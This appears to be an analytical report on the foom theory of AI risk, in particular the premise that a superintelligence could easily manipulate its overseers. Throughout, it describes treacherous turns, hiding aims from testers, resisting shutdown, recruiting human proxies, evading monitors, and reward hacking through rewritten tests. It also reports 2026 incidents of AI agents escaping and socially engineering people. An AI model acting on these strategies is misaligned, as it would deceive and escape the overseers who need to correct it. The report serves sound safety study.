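# The Foom View of AI Risk and Its Assumption That a Superintelligence Can Easily Manipulate Its Overseers

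## The foom view and the ideas needed to judge it

The foom view of artificial intelligence (AI) risk holds that an AI system of roughly human ability could become a superintelligence within hours, weeks or at most months, because AI would be doing the work of improving AI, and that people would then be unable to stop it. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Foom" is slang for the sudden rise, which other writers call a fast or hard takeoff. Most people who hold the view conclude that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take control of the world and probably kill everyone. Many versions of the argument assume that such a system could easily manipulate the people in charge of it.

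### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea predates the word "foom". In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published a paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, remarks that he has only seen people cite it for a single paragraph. That paragraph, which contains the whole argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

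The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series finishes within two years, however many rounds it has, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. But if each improvement makes the next one harder to find by just as much as it makes the designer better, every redesign takes a year, and ten of them take ten years. More generally, if the first round takes time T and each later round takes r times as long as the one before, the total stays below T/(1 − r) when r is less than 1, and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. Good's paragraph is consistent with either case. Foom requires a short first round and a ratio that stays well below 1 for long enough to reach superintelligence.

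Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Its makers would be relying on the machine's own account of how to control it, so their safety would depend on whether that account was honest and whether they could tell. Good's paper nonetheless opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and jefftk thinks Good feared that humanity would otherwise destroy itself.

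Later definitions explicitly included social ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) opens by defining a superintelligence as vastly outperforming the best human minds in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. By this definition, a superintelligence is a better persuader than any human, but that does not mean it could persuade anyone of anything. A chess engine far stronger than the world champion still cannot win with only a king left. Whether persuasion succeeds likewise depends partly on the situation, including what the other person knows, what rules bind them and whom they can ask.

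### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, about how fast and how uneven an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011 in about 700 pages.

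Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", his definition of foom as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate. Fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Local meant that one system would become "way the hell smarter than anything else around", including other AI systems. Such a system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules.

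Hanson opened by asking what would convince an investor that an imaginary company, UberTool, had even a tiny chance of carrying out its plan. UberTool would develop tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could undercut most of the world's industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system to get better at building tools. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

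Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. A computer mouse saves its inventor some time, whereas an AI system that finds a better design for AI improves itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that an economy full of machine intelligences would grow far faster than today's. But Hanson expected many firms to improve step by step and grow together. No single system would get far ahead, because firms would buy, copy and adapt one another's advances, ideas would leak, and shared standards would make the leaked ideas easy to use.

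That part of the dispute matters most for oversight. Suppose twenty firms run AI systems of similar ability, and one system starts to misreport its own test results. The firm's staff may miss it, but customers, insurers, courts and rival firms with equally able systems all have some means of noticing and some reason to act. If that system were instead more capable than the other nineteen combined, outsiders would have nothing to match it, and the only people who might still stop it would be those already overseeing it before it moved ahead. If the rise takes a weekend, that could be whoever was on duty. Under foom, control therefore depends on whether a few people can resist the system they oversee, which is why the ease of manipulating them can look decisive.

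In 2017, Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society at large to worry about AI risk so long before the systems in question might exist. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in line. He granted that these methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show. (Bostrom would not accept the comparison as it stands, because his definition of superintelligence excludes corporations, which he thinks are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects.) Hanson also pointed out that foom requires a team that starts out tiny on a global scale to quickly become better than the rest of the world combined at improving its system or at taking resources from others. This is a stronger claim than that machines will be very smart, or that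 a world of smart machines will grow very fast.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the two men's predictions about fifteen years after their debate began and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a hand-built database of facts which Hanson found promising, would not lead to machine intelligence, and that AI would arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that an improvement to one system would carry over to others. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, but the advances that began in 2012 relied on enormous amounts of computing power.

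This counts against the idea that a lone machine in a basement could overtake the world. It counts less against a system inside a large AI company, which already has the computing power. These predictions also all concern progress up to human-level AI, so none of them tests what happens once AI does the research.

Yudkowsky has conceded part of the point. In a 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, he wrote that AI based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data) had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier during the 2010s than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. Systems had become much more capable while people still did the redesigning. This did not reassure Yudkowsky, who took it as a reminder that reality can be more extreme than the part of his forecast he felt sure of. He felt sure that a mind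 well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would go on to become superintelligent if it could think at high speed, read its own source code and test altered versions of itself.

Under this concession, overseers can study strong systems before any foom begins, which they could not do in the basement story. But ordinary scaling may also bring a system to the threshold sooner than anyone has planned for.

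### Misalignment, power-seeking and oversight

The foom view leads to a prediction of catastrophe only with the further claim that the system would probably be misaligned, meaning that its goals would conflict with what its developers and users intend. A system that did what people wanted need not cause a catastrophe, however fast or far ahead it was.

For example, a company might train an AI system to repair faulty software and score it by how many automatic tests the repaired program passes. Rewriting the tests gets the same score as repairing the program, and is often easier. If training rewards this shortcut often enough, the company ends up with a system that aims to pass tests rather than to repair software. The company did not choose that goal and may not notice it until the software fails in use.

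Misalignment of this kind becomes dangerous because very different goals give a system reasons to take the same few actions. Suppose a system's goal is to move as much cargo as possible through a port over the coming year. If someone switches it off in March, less cargo moves. More computing power, more money and control over the neighbouring ports would all help it move more. The system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if it has no fear of death or love of power. The extreme case is takeover, in which an AI system, or several together, gains control that humans cannot take back.

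The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that superintelligent machines will have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. He may well be right, but the argument does not depend on such a desire. It does have other limits. A system whose task ends at noon gains little by surviving until evening, and a system that gives enough weight to obeying a stop order has a reason to accept shutdown. Whether a real system's reasons to resist shutdown outweigh its reasons to accept it depends on the goals that training has given it, which developers cannot yet determine reliably.

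Overseers are the people with authority to test, restrict, deploy or shut down an AI system, along with the systems they use to do this. For example, a company's test team might ask a new model to break into a practice network while a monitoring program scans every command the model issues. A manager then decides whether to release the model to customers and with what limits, and an engineer can cut off its access if an alarm sounds later.

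A misaligned system has a reason to get past all of these, and it could do so without saying anything. Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen in a 2021 exchange with Tallinn. An early system may plot in plain view. A more capable one works out that its operators are watching and will interfere if they see it plotting, so it hides its plotting. Yudkowsky predicted that the operators would congratulate themselves on their latest fix. The system then behaves well and waits until it is almost certain of winning. The sketch includes having enough power to manipulate the programmers as one of several ways out of confinement, along with being clever enough to escape at any time or having a backup copy.

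### Who holds the view now

MIRI is still the main organization behind the foom view, but its purpose has changed. In 2006, when it was called the Singularity Institute, it was raising money to build a self-improving AI itself. Today it works to persuade the public and policymakers that the world needs an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

The main statement of the foom view is MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which argues that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present understanding is human extinction. Several of its reasons concern speed. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can add computing power to an AI system by connecting more chips, and they, or the system itself, can rewrite its software in a way that nobody can rewrite a brain. The paper's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program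 that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played better than any human.

The Go example favours the foom view, however, because the program could play against itself millions of times and the rules immediately determined who had won. Much of AI research gives slower feedback, and so does learning to sway a particular safety engineer, since no system can practise on one person a million times unnoticed. MIRI is also less specific than Yudkowsky was in 2008. It says that human-level systems are likely to lead "quickly" to superintelligence, which could mean a weekend or a couple of years.

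The best-known version of the case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence built with something like current methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares mean "everyone dies" literally. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the thesis as the claim that whoever builds superhuman AI should expect, by default, to lose control of it. The book became a bestseller. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject its conclusion, wrote that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

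Reviewers objected more to the steps in the argument than to its conclusion. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and said it does not fully explain some of its premises. A review in Lawfare listed three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. How easily a system could manipulate its overseers is part of the second question.

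Exactly a year after their book was published, Yudkowsky and Soares revisited it with a colleague in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which discusses the book in light of a year of alarming events. In May 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. In a similar incident, a system made by Anthropic, another leading AI company, socially engineered people, meaning it tricked or pressured them into serving its ends. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the situation had been considerably worse than that account suggested.

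These events are strong evidence that present systems can act against their developers' intentions and evade oversight for weeks. They are not evidence of foom, since none of the systems redesigned itself into a superintelligence. They also weaken Hanson's 2017 claim, because agents that break into companies are a reason to worry about AI now, whether or not foom ever happens.

The expectation that AI will soon speed up its own development has spread well beyond MIRI. In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, because automated research would fit so much progress into a single year. Someone can expect that much progress in a year without expecting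 it in a week.

### The question about manipulation

In this report, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, honestly or dishonestly. Manipulation is persuasion that uses deception, pressure or the target's weaknesses and goes against the target's interests or considered judgement. The manipulation assumption is the premise that a superintelligence could reliably get its overseers to do what it wants, with little effort and without getting caught.

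Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-play in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, is the most famous support for the premise that a superintelligence could easily manipulate its overseers. Yet his own 2021 sketch lists manipulation as only one of several ways an AI could escape. How much the case for near-certain catastrophe depends on the premise is therefore determined by how easy the other routes are. If they are easy enough, a critic who proves that overseers are hard to manipulate has ruled out only one route. If they are not, the case relies on a claim about human weakness that researchers can at least partly test.

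## Write out the argument and mark where manipulation enters

Written out as premises, the foom case for catastrophe runs as follows:

1. An AI system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within hours, weeks or at most months.
2. The resulting system is misaligned.
3. Its goals give it reasons to seek power and to resist shutdown.
4. At first, humans hold the levers it needs, such as the off switch, the network connection, money, factories and armies.
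5. The system gets past those humans.
6. Nobody can undo the result.

If all six hold, the result is a takeover.

Published versions of the case cover premise 5 only briefly. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reduces the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to eight propositions. One of them covers premises 4 to 6 together, stating that a system sufficiently more intelligent than its rivals will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination. Benthall rejects the conclusion but accepts this proposition for the sake of argument and disputes the claim about speed instead. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, also uses a single premise at this point, that a superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring everything on Earth, including humans, under its control. In an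 episode of the podcast Conversations with Coleman with Yudkowsky, computer scientist Scott Aaronson and AI critic Gary Marcus, the case takes a few sentences, which go straight from a system that is smarter than humanity and indifferent to it to "You probably end up dead".

None of these versions includes manipulating overseers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, lists manipulation as one of several ways to lose control. Others are escape, in which a system copies itself to computers it controls, and reliance, in which organisations come to depend on a system for so many decisions that they can no longer switch it off. The survey also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks AI could defeat all of humanity combined and says that by "defeat" he does not mean "subtly manipulate us".

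In principle, then, the argument does not require manipulation. But a system that starts out as software on someone else's computers has few ways to affect the world, and the most obvious is talking to people.

Premise 5 also needs some mechanism, because intelligence and power are different. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, quotes at length from a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this objection. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks what happens if it is more like an elephant, which is far cleverer than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do.

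### Four jobs for manipulation

Bostrom explains the mechanism with a list of six "superpowers". Intelligence amplification lets a system make itself smarter, and strategising lets it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation helps it escape control and win support. Hacking also helps it escape, and gets it computers and money. Technology research yields weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity earns money to spend on the rest.

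In *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. To have the social superpower, a system would have to outdo all politicians, advertisers, preachers and intelligence services together, so outtalking every living politician would not be enough. But a system need not start with all six superpowers, since one that is strong at AI research could use that skill to build the social skill it lacks.

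In Bostrom's takeover story, a system that has undergone an intelligence explosion first prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping if it has to. Then it acts openly, perhaps by killing everyone at the outset. Manipulation would occur mostly in the secret phase, where it could serve four purposes.

**Hiding its aims during testing.** Bostrom calls this danger the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes years in which smarter cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. In one of Bostrom's stranger variants, a system might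 malfunction on purpose to teach the engineers a falsely reassuring lesson, because it expects them to give its successor similar goals.

One of his examples involves no deception during the tests. A system has the goal of making the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to be useful and pleasant. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The testers read its earlier behaviour correctly, so being better at detecting lies would not have helped them. They failed to foresee what the same goal would lead to once the system had more options.

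**Winning release or avoiding shutdown.** Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects self-preserving systems to convince their overseers that an off switch is a needless liability. In Bostrom's story, though, good test results, excited researchers and an industry with money at stake are enough to get the system released without it having to argue. Persuasion matters here mainly when someone with authority is inclined to say no.

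**Recruiting people to act in the physical world.** Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a rogue system would still need human labour if robots were not good enough. It could covertly influence leaders, pay people and companies for tasks, or hack infrastructure. They also note that the head of an organisation can now work entirely remotely, so a system may need only an internet connection to direct people. The people it recruits need not know who they are working for. If a laboratory technician would refuse the work if they knew who had ordered it, hiding this from them is manipulation, even if the pay is good.

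**Preventing a joint human response.** A system with freedom and helpers still faces governments and companies that could together shut down the data centres it runs on. It needs them to act late, disagree or doubt the danger. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, describes a suitable technique, changing what people expect others to do. If every general believes that the others support a coup, each has a reason to support it too, which makes the belief true. Similarly, a government that expects its rivals to keep their systems running has a reason to keep its own running.

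These jobs require manipulating different people. A handful of testers may decide whether a system looks safe, while a joint response involves thousands of officials, many of whom will never communicate with the system.

### Four strengths of persuasion

"Easily manipulate" can mean very different levels of ability, and Linch's tiers of human skill cover most of the range. They rise from the median person to the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson closing a sale or a diplomat negotiating, and then to the human peak. Linch's examples of the peak include Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Linch calls persuasion superhuman when it is meaningfully better than this peak on several important dimensions. Persuasion can meet this definition without hypnosis or "cognitive exploits", which are inputs that hijack human thinking as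 a software exploit hijacks a program.

Some people do have something like hypnosis in mind. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems may at some point "know exactly what words to say to make us do what they want". That gives four versions of the assumption:

- **Professional:** as good as a competent human persuader working in their own trade.
- **Peak human:** as good as the best humans.
- **Superhuman:** clearly better than any human.
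- **Near-total control:** able to make almost anyone do almost anything through text.

Linch places mid-2026 systems between professional and peak human in laboratory conversations, and between the median person and the professional in the real world.

Opinions differ on when AI systems will become more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. One reason to expect it late, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, is that people's reproductive success has long depended on persuading one another, so evolution has selected for that skill much more strongly than for mathematical ability.

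Premise 1 does not settle this, since general ability could grow explosively while persuasion lagged. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence *I* as optimisation power *O*, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance *R*, its resistance to improvement:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

If *O* rises linearly with *I* and *R* stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if *R* also rises linearly with *I*, then *I* eventually grows only linearly. Good's argument also allows this slow case.

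Benthall then argues that social manipulation depends partly on predicting people. A system can speed up its predictions by rewriting its own code, but it cannot gather new data about people without observing or interacting with them. This limit is looser than it looked in 2015, because today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and converse with people all over the world. They probably have enough information about people in general, but they may well have too little about the few people whose decisions matter.

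The table gives a rough judgement of which jobs each strength could do.

| Strength | Hiding its aims | Winning release or avoiding shutdown | Recruiting people | Preventing a joint response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Possible if testers look only at behaviour | Where overseers already lean towards yes | Some of the many it approaches | Adds confusion, little more |
| Peak human | Little better | Can win over some doubters, given time | Skilled and loyal followers too | Can delay and divide for a while |
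| Superhuman | Better at explaining away odd results | Good odds against one person, unclear against several who confer | Yes, with fewer failed approaches | Possible, unless rivals have similar systems |
| Near-total control | Fools any person, but not an automatic monitor | Yes, if someone with authority reads its messages | Yes | Yes, if it can reach enough key people |

A system needs persuasive skill least when hiding its aims. It mostly needs to know what the testers measure, and it could hide its aims by saying very little.

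When a system recruits helpers, its skill at manipulation matters more for keeping the effort secret than for how many helpers it gets. Suppose it writes to a million people, one in ten thousand agrees to help, and one in a hundred reports the approach. It gains a hundred helpers and triggers ten thousand reports. A patient professional persuader can find the hundred helpers, but finding them without triggering the reports takes a much better judge of people. The manipulation assumption requires that ability because it holds that the system would not get caught.

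### Is slightly superhuman enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligence could take over without near-total control of anyone. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each won control of a large state with only human abilities. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever military infrastructure they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI system slightly more persuasive than these men could help one or more human proxies gain power. It could then use the state's labour to build whatever it needed to stop depending on people. The post presents this route as a minimum and says a real system would probably find faster ones.

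The post grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought that power has something like an efficient market, where others notice and push back when someone starts gaining power in a new way. An attacker can take control of a computer suddenly, but a society adapts to strange events.

Survivorship bias is an obvious weakness in the historical evidence. History books contain many people who sought absolute power and got it, but little about the far larger number who tried and failed. The post replies that open, calculated ambition on this scale is rare in the population but much more common among dictators, so ambition must have helped. It probably did, but suppose ambition and talent raise a person's chance of ruling a country a thousandfold, from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. Nearly every dictator would then be ambitious and talented, but 9,999 out of 10,000 ambitious, talented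 people would still fail.

Luck has a similar effect. Lenin spent years failing before World War I gave him his chance. The post answers that an AI system could also wait, and could back many proxies at once and drop the ones that make no progress. If each of a thousand proxies has an independent one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But each proxy might also talk. If each has an independent 1% chance of exposing the system, the chance that none of the thousand does is about 1 in 23,000.

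Waiting also fits badly with foom. Hitler took more than thirteen years to get from joining his party to becoming chancellor. A system that needed as long would give its overseers more than thirteen years to study it and build rivals to it.

Rivals also pushed back, and coalitions defeated both Bonaparte and Hitler. The post is right that some dictators kept power for life, but premise 6 requires a result that nobody can undo, and a dictator's death has ended many regimes. An AI system has an advantage here because it need not die.

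Cult founders are a weaker example than dictators. The post concedes that adult converts are hard to win and that religions have grown mostly in other ways, such as through high birth rates and conquest. One commenter doubts that cult founders relied mainly on words, since Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games. Another replies that an AI system can use images and voice as well as text, and could recruit a charismatic person to do what it cannot.

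In the post's most worrying scenario, a system gains power without going through politics, by winning over the head of an AI company. It could then use the company's models, which write software that runs almost everywhere, to spread spyware and hidden flaws. According to the post, such leaders would probably be easier targets than most people because they already believe AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have made. This may be a good reason to expect misplaced trust, which does not require a superhuman persuader. But it does not show that one trusting executive could act on that trust without anyone else in the company noticing.

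History therefore shows only that persuasion at the best human level, together with force, organisation and luck, has sometimes won control of a state, usually over years and in public view. This is far from reliable, easy and unnoticed manipulation. But it is enough to make a superhuman persuader dangerous, since even a one in ten chance of losing a country to one would be alarming.

### "It would outsmart you"

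Defenders of the Foom view often reply to a proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would see it coming. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), applies this reply to the simplest safeguard, the off switch. The argument is that the system is smarter than you, so it has already thought of anything you can think of. It will have disabled the switch. If it couldn't, it will have copied itself across the internet, and if you kept it off the internet, it will have found a way on.

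This reply applies equally to a padlock and to the best safeguard anyone will ever devise, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. It is also hard to see what observation would count against it. Aaronson told the podcaster Filan (2023) that if you assume a sudden step to a being as far beyond people as people are beyond orangutans, you have already assumed that resisting it is futile.

However, Aaronson disagrees mostly with premise 1. He grants that if harmless-looking systems suddenly gave way to ones that plotted in secret, humanity would probably be doomed. But he expects the ability to deceive to grow gradually, with many clumsy failures along the way. In his example, someone asked a GPT model for a sorting program that would secretly treat the number five differently, and the model wrote a condition labelled "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson put this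 at about the level of a preschooler. If he is right, overseers will see many bad lies before they face a good one. Under foom, the good one might come only days after the bad ones, and overseers might miss it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues make a broader objection, mainly to the idea that friendly systems hide alien motives. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they write, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They also expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. This stage would give people time to notice problems and correct them.

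In November 2025 they wrote that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. This is still true as worded, but after the break-outs of 2026, good everyday behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than they took it to be. A commenter on their essay also defends reasoning ahead of the evidence, arguing that if a person can work out a deceptive strategy that current systems can't carry out, that is some reason to worry about systems that could. This argument shows that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is.

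The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), traces the difficulty to the treacherous turn. He compares Bostrom to sceptical theists, who hold that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly holds that behaviour which looks safe is little evidence of safety, because a superintelligence may have plans beyond human understanding. Bostrom allows that a system might fail hard tests on purpose and disguise its thoughts in case programmers are reading them. Danaher sees two possible responses to this argument. One is to treat it as absurd, since by the same reasoning IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might have been hiding its plans. The other is to accept it and conclude that all AI research should stop at once.

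A test that a dangerous system might recognise can still provide weak evidence of safety. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe one passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system recognises nearly every test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 51%. If it recognises fewer tests and passes half the time, a pass raises the probability to 66%. Testers can therefore improve the evidence by making tests harder to recognise. Bengio and colleagues also suggest making a system believe that its developers are about to replace it, which would give a system with hidden aims a reason to act before it was ready. They add that such experiments require great care.

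Defenders, including Yudkowsky, answer the charge of untestability with an analogy to chess. Everyone can predict that the best chess engine will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. They argue that we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would get past its overseers, even if we don't know how it would do so.

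This is a good answer to anyone who demands the exact method. But we are confident in the engine because of thousands of past games, rules that neither side can change, and equal forces at the start. Premise 4 gives the system a bad starting position, and greater skill makes up for that only up to a point, as with the engine that has only a king left.

Outside chess, the rules can change in favour of either side. Overseers can refuse to talk, limit the system to yes-or-no answers, have another AI check its claims, or end the interaction. The system may find actions that its overseers did not know were possible, as hackers regularly do. The chess analogy therefore suggests that a much more capable system will probably win if it has enough ways to win, which depends on its job and the safeguards.

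Aaronson's proposal shows what overseers can gain by setting the rules. He suggests planting a cryptographic backdoor during training, so that a secret input known only to humans switches the system off. The system might suspect that the backdoor exists and still be unable to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch, so the objection that "it will have thought of that" does not defeat the proposal. When Aaronson described the method, it had been proved only for shallow networks. Someone must also decide when to use the secret input, and the system could still try to persuade that person not to.

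### Switching versions under challenge

Whether the system's manipulation would succeed depends on which of the four strengths it has, and people on both sides often change the strength mid-argument. A defender may begin by claiming that no safeguard involving people can work, because a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. A critic objects that there is no evidence for such a power. The defender then answers, reasonably, that the system only has to be better than the best human persuader. This is much easier to believe, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that some safeguards involving people will fail and others may hold. To keep the original conclusion, the defender still needs the claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

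Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a superintelligence a 5% chance of near-total control, a 65% chance of being superhuman at persuasion without that power, and a 30% chance of being no better than the best humans. Suppose manipulation would defeat oversight 99%, 20% and 5% of the time in these three cases. The overall chance is then

0.05 × 0.99 + 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19,

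or about 19%. Someone who mixes the versions takes the 70% chance that the system is at least superhuman, multiplies it by the 99% that belongs to near-total control, and arrives at 69%.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they assume that refuting near-total control settles the matter. Moving the 5% from near-total control to the superhuman case lowers the overall chance only from 19% to about 16%.

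## Judge how much time overseers would have

How easily a system can manipulate its overseers depends partly on what they have seen before. If the ability to deceive grows gradually, as Aaronson expects, overseers can learn from clumsy attempts first. For example, one system reports a test it never ran, an engineer finds no trace of the test, and the company stops accepting results without a log. A year later, a better system alters the logs, someone notices, and the company moves them to a machine the system cannot reach. A highly skilled manipulator would then face people who had caught dozens of weaker ones. If the ability to deceive grows by the same amount in three weeks, overseers may face a strong manipulator without ever having encountered a weaker one.

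A slow rise has its own danger, because if a company trains its systems to stop telling the lies it catches, they may still tell the lies it cannot catch. Slowness therefore helps only if overseers get better at detecting deception faster than training makes it harder to detect.

Manipulation can also speed up the rise. Suppose a company's rules require a two-week human review each time its best system doubles in capability. Ten doublings then take at least 20 weeks, however fast the system works, unless someone waives the reviews. The system might persuade someone to do that, although a company that fears a rival may do it anyway.

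Each assumption, if true, makes the other more plausible, but neither is evidence for the other. Someone who believes in foom because overseers would be helpless, and believes overseers would be helpless because of foom, is reasoning in a circle.

### Learning to manipulate without practice

A fast rise also gives the system little time to practise on people, who respond at human speed. If winning an engineer's trust takes a week, the system has time for only four attempts in a row on that engineer during a four-week rise, however quickly it thinks. It could approach thousands of other people in parallel, but this would mostly teach it about people in general rather than about that engineer.

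The AI could instead practise on simulations, with another AI system playing a cautious engineer through thousands of conversations a day. But the skill might not carry over to real people. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a general form of this doubt in a discussion reported by the Chinese journalist 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Asked why an explosion of superintelligence might still not have happened by 2036, Millidge suggested that systems might excel on every benchmark and still never close the gap between simulation and the real world.

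Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, is less reassured. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His claim covers all of the system's abilities, including hacking and inventing technology, so it could be true even if the system were a mediocre manipulator.

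A system could plausibly learn to persuade people as well as a good professional does from its training text, with little live practice. Practice on the targets themselves matters most for learning to control a few particular people reliably without any of them noticing.

### A model of the feedback

How fast AI capabilities rise depends on two opposing effects. In the loop Good described, better AI systems do research faster. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work.

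To speak of capability doubling, we need a unit. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, measures capability in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that trains with three times as much computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient has six times the effective compute.

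Now suppose each doubling multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by *h*. The ratio *r* from Good's argument, how long each round takes compared with the one before, is then *h*/*s*. If the first doubling takes time *T*, ten take

*T*(1 − *r*¹⁰)/(1 − *r*),

or simply 10*T* when *r* is 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next one needs 1.3 times as much work, *r* is about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If research instead becomes 1.3 times as fast and the work grows 1.5 times, *r* is about 1.15 and each doubling takes about 15% more time. With the work growing 1.3 times, each doubling would have to make research 2.6 times as fast for the next to take half as long.

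| Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | About 4 hours | About 6 months |
| 13% less time than the last | About 26 days | About 17 months |
| The same time as the last | 3 months | 30 months |
| 15% more time than the last | About 10½ months | About 61 months |

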